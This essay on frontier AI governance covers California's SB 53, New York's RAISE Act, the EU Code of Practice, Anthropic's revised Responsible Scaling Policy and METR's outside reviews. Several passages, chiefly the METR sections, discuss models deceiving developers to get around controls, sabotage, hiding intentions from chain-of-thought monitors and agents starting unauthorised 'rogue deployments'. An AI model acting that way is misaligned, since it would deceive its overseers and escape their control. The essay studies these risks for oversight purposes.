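|---|---|---|---|
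| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish any material change to the framework and justify it | Large developers | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
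| Send a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

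The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, protection of model weights and the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

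As a side effect, a developer takes on more legal risk by writing a precise framework, since violations become easier to prove. If Larkfield promises a 95% filter within 30 days and misses the deadline, the attorney general can take it to court on day 31, while a developer that says it "may utilize" certain thresholds, as xAI did, risks very little. The ten required subjects limit this vagueness only slightly, because the developer must describe how it "approaches" each one but the statute sets no minimum for the approach. The $1 million penalty also adds little pressure, as it is about 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

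The ban on false statements may be the stronger provision. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. So if Larkfield published a status record and marked its filter "closed" while knowing that the filter had failed, the entry would be unlawful. The ban makes a published record more trustworthy, but it also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to advise against keeping one, because the company may have to defend every entry.

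The statute seems to let a developer change its framework on the first of the month, release a model under the new terms on the tenth and publish the change on the thirtieth. For almost three weeks, outsiders would be comparing the model with an outdated framework.

The incident rules cover fewer events than the word "incident" suggests. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model counts if the model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. So if a model broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, the developer might not have to report it.

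Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. If a dispute arises, there should be an original to compare with the published text.

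People disagree about whether SB 53 provides for verification. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check the industry's claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's reading is closer to the text, because the emergency office receives summaries that developers write and has no routine power under the statute to inspect a model or a company's files. Carnegie's description better fits a system that California could build on the law.

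SB 53 requires something like a status record, but only for complaints. When an employee responsible for managing critical risks reports a danger or a violation through a large developer's internal channel, the developer must update that employee every month on its investigation and the action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The legislature could have required similar regular updates on safety commitments.

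*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office on 18 November, recommends that California go further and set baseline safety standards itself rather than leave them to companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing from training through to deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law, although the governor has already signed two bills on outside assessors. If the legislature adopts the standards, a developer could no longer protect itself by promising little.

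### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. A permanent office matters because someone has to maintain the regulator's half of a shared status record.

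Illinois has added safety audits to the transparency plans and incident reports found in the other state laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Of the three states, Illinois has done the most to name a checker, one of the seven parts. Crowell & Moring also note that Congress is considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose provisions on internal risk management and independent evaluation resemble both the state laws and the accord.

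The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the underlying duties have applied to every developer since August of that year. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, and requiring developers to restrict models or withdraw them from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

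Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model, and they must keep the reports up to date. Of these regimes, this one comes closest to a status record because the Office holds a document for each model and can demand the evidence behind it, though the public sees much less of this material.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that frontier AI rules in different places share many elements, including a safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ: RAISE sets 72 hours, while rules elsewhere use tiered schedules. A developer that operates in all these places therefore needs its own record of which deadline applies to which event. It could share that record with regulators with little extra effort.

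### The records that exist today

The Midas Project, an outside group, runs a public tracker called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' published safety policies. Such a log is one part of a status record, and it is valuable because companies don't always announce their edits. But the Midas Project can only see what companies publish, so Watchtower would not show that a company had stopped following a policy it left unchanged.

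METR's comparison of frameworks comes closer to a shared baseline, because a reader can look up how different companies worded the same kind of promise. But several of the frameworks have changed since METR compared them at the end of 2025. METR also set out to compare only what companies had written, so it didn't record whether they kept their promises.

The filings at California's Office of Emergency Services cover internal deployment, about which the public knows least, and a developer that fails to send them can face a penalty. But the summaries of internal risk and the incident reports are both exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which developers or models were involved. The office must review incident reports,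 but the statute doesn't require it to compare the summaries of internal risk with the developer's framework.

Nobody has joined these pieces together. A researcher who wanted to know whether a particular upgrade was finished could find the promise in METR's comparison and later edits to that promise in Watchtower, but would still have to ask the company.

### Box-ticking, secrets and stale entries

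Critics of formal records worry that staff will work to close entries instead of making models safer. Under the accord, for example, a company could meet all five December promises without changing any of its models. Writing entries around results helps, because Larkfield can't close its entry by filing a document about filters. But some of the most important safety work has no pass mark. No percentage can yet settle whether a model would deceive its developer, and a regulator with a long list of countable items may neglect the question for that reason. The French engineers who resisted a numerical limit had a similar and reasonable fear.

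A record can cover such work if some of its entries are open questions. An entry might read, "We do not know whether our monitors would catch a model that hides its reasoning", and list an owner, the experiments under way and a date for the next review. It would stay open for a long time because the question would remain unresolved.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Even the heading of an entry can help an attacker. If the record shows that Larkfield's cyber filter is "triggered", a thief knows that a model worth stealing exists and that its safeguards are unfinished. The regulator could hold the full entry and publish only its number, owner, due date and state, delaying even that where the state is sensitive. SB 53's redaction rule could serve as a template, since readers at least learn that something is missing and what kind of thing it is. This would not satisfy an engineer who worries about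 lawsuits, and supporters of records should concede that records will make people somewhat less candid. But specialists can still talk freely by phone about a suspected flaw and enter in the record only what the developer agrees to do about it.

An outdated record can be worse than none, because people trust it. The main defence is to link each entry to a model version, so that when Larkfield prepares build 4.2, the old result stops counting until someone repeats the test. But developers update their models constantly, and evaluators can't repeat every test after every small change, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require retesting. SB 53 leaves this decision to the developer, whose framework must describe how it determines that a model is "substantially modified". A developer can therefore keep relying on old test results by defining the term narrowly. A regulator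 that wanted a reliable record would settle that definition before any other entry.

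## The case for commitments that developers can revise

A status record can flag an outdated test result, but the promise itself can also become outdated. Some people at frontier developers think this happens so often that firm promises made years ahead do harm. Keeping an old promise may mean that staff spend months on a safeguard that no longer matters much, or that a careful company stops work while less careful rivals continue. These people would rather companies publish their plans and their view of the risks, and change the plans as they learn.

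Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of this view. The company has revised the policy eight times since September 2023 and given reasons for the changes.

### From a pause to a roadmap

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such measures.

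Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic turned its list of thresholds and safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the current policy in November. In place of the pause, the company added:

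- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments.
- A risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and the riskier internal ones. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- External review, in which an outside body reads a nearly complete version of the risk report and publishes its comments. This is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

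The table summarises each revision, using the changelog and Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; no fixed list of tests | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the duty to define the tests for the next safety level in advance; adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Mixed |
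| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removes the pause; adds the roadmap, risk reports and external review | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
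| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; Anthropic must disclose redactions but may show the full risk report to fewer staff | Mixed |

The first revision shows why people interpret these changes so differently. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it doubled the interval to six months. The facts fit both a supporter's view that the company learned its deadline encouraged rushed work and a critic's view that it missed a deadline and then relaxed it.

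### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He gave his reasons in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself and not for the company.

He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to give regulators tested practices to adopt, and to spread a shared understanding of the risks. He did not expect them to make one company stop while others continued.

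Karnofsky argues that the push worked when the target was hard but achievable. To make its models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic needed cooperation from researchers, engineers, customer staff and partner companies, all of whom had other priorities. He believes it would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. A commenter on his post doubted that this was much of an achievement, estimating that someone could still jailbreak nearly any model with about ten hours of effort. The commenter admitted having spent only about five hours on the question.

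By contrast, most people understood the next level to require protecting the model's weights against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either pursue efforts that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

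Karnofsky also thinks a pause would have achieved little, because of what he calls the "grey zone". Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses in this grey zone cannot prove to others that they should pause too. He expects that it would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

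Karnofsky's most important point is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude from the tests that models lacked the relevant capabilities. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, its own policy would have forced it to slow down or stop, at enormous cost. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

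Other evidence makes this worry credible. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Subjective judgements are the easiest for a large financial interest to distort without anybody lying.

Suppose Larkfield's tests of a new model give an ambiguous result. Every manager has a reason to favour the reassuring interpretation if crossing the threshold means a six-month pause that costs $3 billion, but few people will bother to argue if it means a $5 million outside review. Karnofsky's solution makes it easier to be honest about the threshold by reducing the consequence of crossing it, but a smaller consequence also does less to protect people if the model is dangerous.

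Another way to reduce the pressure is to let an outside reviewer decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but calls it high-stakes, because a company would struggle to rebut an unreasonable judgment in public without discussing sensitive details. He also calls it experimental, because Anthropic has almost no experience with it. These are reasons to introduce outside review carefully, but they don't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause to get honest assessments.

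It is too early to know whether softer goals will motivate staff as well as the old threat did. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough. One early result supports him. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording and records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

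### Rivals and rule-makers

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. If one company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Even Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile blog post, accepts this argument.

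If competition is the problem, though, a company can still promise to stop when there is none. In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' protections if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. These promises follow from Kaplan's argument, but Anthropic judges whether the conditions are met, and the condition for a delay will rarely be met in a close race.

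In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their support is consistent with Kaplan's view that restraint has to be collective, though supporting such a call is much easier than acting on it.

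The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a related case about law, which Gallagher of the Midas Project reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing safety measures, because AI changes too fast for legislators to identify the best standards and people who understand the technology should lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies. In the United States, an expert nonprofit sets accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. No similar body exists for AI yet, but one could update its standards quickly without letting any company rewrite its own.

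### The critics' case

A regulator cannot rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes too burdensome. An official deciding in 2025 whether the law needed a rule on pausing could have looked at Anthropic's policy, concluded that the most cautious developer already had such a rule, and decided against legislating. A year later, the promise would have been gone and there would have been no law in its place. In July 2024, in a passage Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

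Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the commenter who doubted the jailbreak defences recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The commenter had told them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. People who relied on that impression have a fair complaint, even if the policy's terms allowed the change.

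Some revisions also came just before the old text would have applied. According to the changelog, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for the next safety level on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4. The spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had instead cited the October 2024 revision. Eight days before the release, the company also stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that misuse of the model was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be correct, but a company about to miss a security standard would also have had a reason to make this argument.

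Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and its reviewers largely share its concerns. Still, the critics would expect four similar retreats if competition wears down voluntary promises, and so would Kaplan, who thinks no company can keep such a promise alone.

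Karnofsky replies that Anthropic cannot revise its policy whenever it likes, because the rewrite took him a year of effort. He wants people to judge each change on its merits without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. This is reasonable, but the resistance he met came from inside the company, and regulators could not see it or add to it.

### A detailed policy and a thin one

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Nathan Calvin, another critic, complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Only this vague document was enforceable under the law, because the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary.

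Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the most severe risks instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas laws such as SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds. This explains why the company might want a second document, but not why that document should lack binding safeguards. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

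SB 53 probably helped make the compliance framework thin, since precise promises carry more legal risk under it, and the timing fits. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the law does not explain well why Anthropic removed the pause. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, about seven months before California enacted SB 53. Once Anthropic had a separate document to comply with the law, it also had less legal reason to weaken the voluntary one.

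Having two documents may also weaken California's rule that a large developer must publish and justify material changes to its framework. If the rule applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could remove the pause from its other policy without having to publish or justify the change. Anthropic explained the change anyway, but another company might not.

### A threshold met by expectation

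In November 2026 Anthropic applied one of its revised thresholds to itself, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. In the second case, the doubling must plausibly be due in large part to automation, and progress must be likely to accelerate further.

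Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, together they would produce ninefold growth (3 × 3). At double the rate, growth would be about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

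One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The case shows the advantage of a trigger that relies on judgement. Benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. But it is hard for outsiders to check a forecast. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

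The declaration also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest when crossing a threshold has milder consequences. Under the current policy, crossing this one leads to more security research, detailed logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and further reports, but no automatic pause. Anthropic may instead have been writing for investors, who can sue a company that hides a known risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

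Anthropic's policy is unclear about when the duty to obtain an outside review begins. One part commits Anthropic to reviewed risk reports once it meets the threshold. Another requires a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, promised on 5 November to publish a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

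### Revision with notice

Developers' policies differ in how easily they let a developer weaken its commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or invite comments.

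Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, writing that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since revised its text, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

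A middle position would let developers revise any commitment if they give notice and reasons, preserve the old version and invite outside comment. They would have to publish a change 30 days before making it, rather than within 30 days afterwards as SB 53 requires, but could still tighten a safeguard immediately. Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening, which would sometimes be difficult for mixed revisions such as version 3.4. The simplest solution is to require advance notice for any revision that loosens even one duty.

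Such a rule would have mattered most in May 2025. Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard for insider theft, delay the release or admit that it could not meet the standard.

When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it met two of the four conditions. It gave detailed reasons and kept the old versions online, although its policy page has marked-up comparisons for the next three versions but not for version 3.0. But the new policy took effect the day Anthropic announced it, and the outside comments it had sought were private.

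If Anthropic had published a draft on 24 February with 30 days' notice, the pause would have remained in force until 26 March, and readers could have suggested corrections before then. Readers pointed out after publication that the AI research threshold could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, which are very different tests. Anthropic fixed the wording in April. With a draft, readers could also have asked for compulsory outside review at an earlier stage. Karnofsky agrees that this would ideally have come sooner and partly blames a lack of time.

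Critics could also have proposed keeping the pause but adding the escape clause METR suggested in 2023. The clause would let a company continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks, but require it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thinks nobody would have reacted to such a declaration, and other developers would have learned to drop their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. Anthropic's board might well have agreed with him and removed the pause anyway, but legislators would have had a month to decide whether to put a similar requirement into law.

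## The case for independent auditors, and what they have been able to confirm

With a month's notice, outsiders would know what a developer plans to change, but not whether it has been following its existing commitments. Someone with access to the company has to check that. Government testers can, but in Britain and the United States their findings mostly stay private. An independent auditor could examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion.

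Brundage and colleagues doubt that greater openness alone would be enough. Companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and most readers could not interpret them. Investors have a similar problem with company accounts, so they rely on an accountant who has seen the books. Companies also share secrets, under strict terms, with possible buyers and with the specialists they hire to test their security by attacking it.

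A model could pass every test and still be stored on a server that thieves can easily break into, so the proposed auditors would also read records of safety decisions, see how the company allocates its computing power, interview staff and examine internal deployment. They would choose their own tests instead of only confirming the results of tests the company had picked. They would also state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse if any of those conditions stopped being true, much as an entry in a status record lapses when a new model version is released.

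Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, and would gain from more demand for audits. But another author, Dean Ball, thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger because it does not prescribe safety measures. Authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, but audits evidently appeal to some people who dislike detailed rules.

### Four levels of assurance

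"Audit" can mean anything from two weeks of testing to permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that could withstand deception.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | What it cannot rule out | Feasible now? |
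|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | How a particular system behaves | That the company left out or misstated something important | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential material, and less of the company's word | How the company as a whole manages its risks | A determined effort to mislead the auditor | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
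| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across all the relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Some serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that do not depend on the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for | No |

If Larkfield ran a test that went badly and told nobody, an AAL-1 auditor would probably never find out. An AAL-2 auditor might find the result in meeting minutes or hear about it from an engineer. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to rule out any such result anywhere in the company, which would require technical tools that nobody has built yet.

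The paper recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally. This is a modest recommendation, given the paper's premise that outsiders are right to distrust companies, because at AAL-1 they would still have to trust much of what a company tells them. The paper probably starts there because few auditors are ready to do more.

### Narrower kinds of review

An outside reviewer could do something simpler and check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, work through the choices involved:

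- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer may consider
- how the reviewer judges compliance
- what the public learns
- how the findings affect later development and deployment
- when reviews take place

For each choice, they describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches, so a company could, for example, be cautious about publication while giving the reviewer wide access. They accept that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, and they suggest borrowing precautions from other industries.

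Developers have described a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the company's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the company lacks. The paper recommends them "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance. The developer decides when to call in an assessor and how deeply the assessor may investigate.

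Some of the Forum's caution is justified. Qualified assessors are scarce, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and the exact original prompts, which a company may be unable to share safely. The Forum also accepts that replication often reveals mistakes in the original testing. But if each company decides whether to invite assessors, those with the most to hide can decline, and readers will learn the least about them.

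### Five reviews by METR

METR's published reviews are the best available evidence of what an outside assessor can confirm. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the same question for Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined whether that model could take over scientific research.

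METR has also done two broader investigations in which it built its own case instead of criticising a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| Review | What METR saw | What readers could not see | What METR concluded | What METR took on trust |
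|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full risk report, a draft internal review, samples of test data, written and spoken answers | Some details of training and of differences between models; Anthropic's answers to a checklist | Risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low | Estimates of computing power; most of the checklist answers |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | The full risk report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of the report; the private correspondence | Risk is very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims are weak | Anthropic's private accounts of its own tests |
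| May 2026, automated research | The questions in a staff survey, an internal review, some results of internal monitoring | The supporting documents; there were no specific redactions to assess | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish this | Summaries of follow-up conversations with staff |
| February to March 2026, four companies | Each company's most capable internal models with their raw reasoning; information about use and monitoring | Details that the companies removed or made anonymous, often without any note | Agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but not make them highly robust | Much of what the companies reported about their own practices |
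| November 2026, Anthropic | Unreleased models' benchmark scores, data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use; about fifteen interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before | The accuracy of the data; staff's estimates of their own productivity |

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents that run on their own without any human knowing or having given permission.

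### What inside access uncovered

The October 2025 pilot produced the best example of an outsider finding something the company had missed. METR asked Anthropic to confirm each assumption on a checklist. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. If training rewards or punishes the content of this reasoning, the model may learn to leave bad intentions out of it, making them harder for people monitoring the reasoning to detect.

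Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its risk report. METR attributed the original answer to internal miscommunication. Honesty could not have prevented the error, because the people who filled in the checklist believed what they wrote. Finding it required an outsider to press for details and Anthropic to be willing to check.

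Anthropic made other improvements to the draft report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the report, says that Anthropic's team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that it chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

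Private correspondence can also make an assessor more worried. In March 2026 Anthropic told METR that the method used in one set of experiments had been faulty, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably less capable on that test than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments.

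By the autumn, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

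The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's policy, so readers would want to know how close the company thought it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Nobody outside Anthropic could have reached that judgement without access to the private report.

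### A survey of sixteen people

METR's finding in May was harsher. Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but the model had become too good for most of its tests for this. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The public report said that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

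METR got the survey questions and found several problems. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 45% or 1%. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and one table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's earlier experiments had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps their work.

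The answers were also not unanimous at first. Five of the 16 people originally gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement likely within three months, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Nobody asked the other 11, whose answers implied less risk, whether they had been too optimistic about safety.

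One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question and counted the reply with the others. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate, and Anthropic agreed to correct it.

METR therefore found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of use without any credible sign that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

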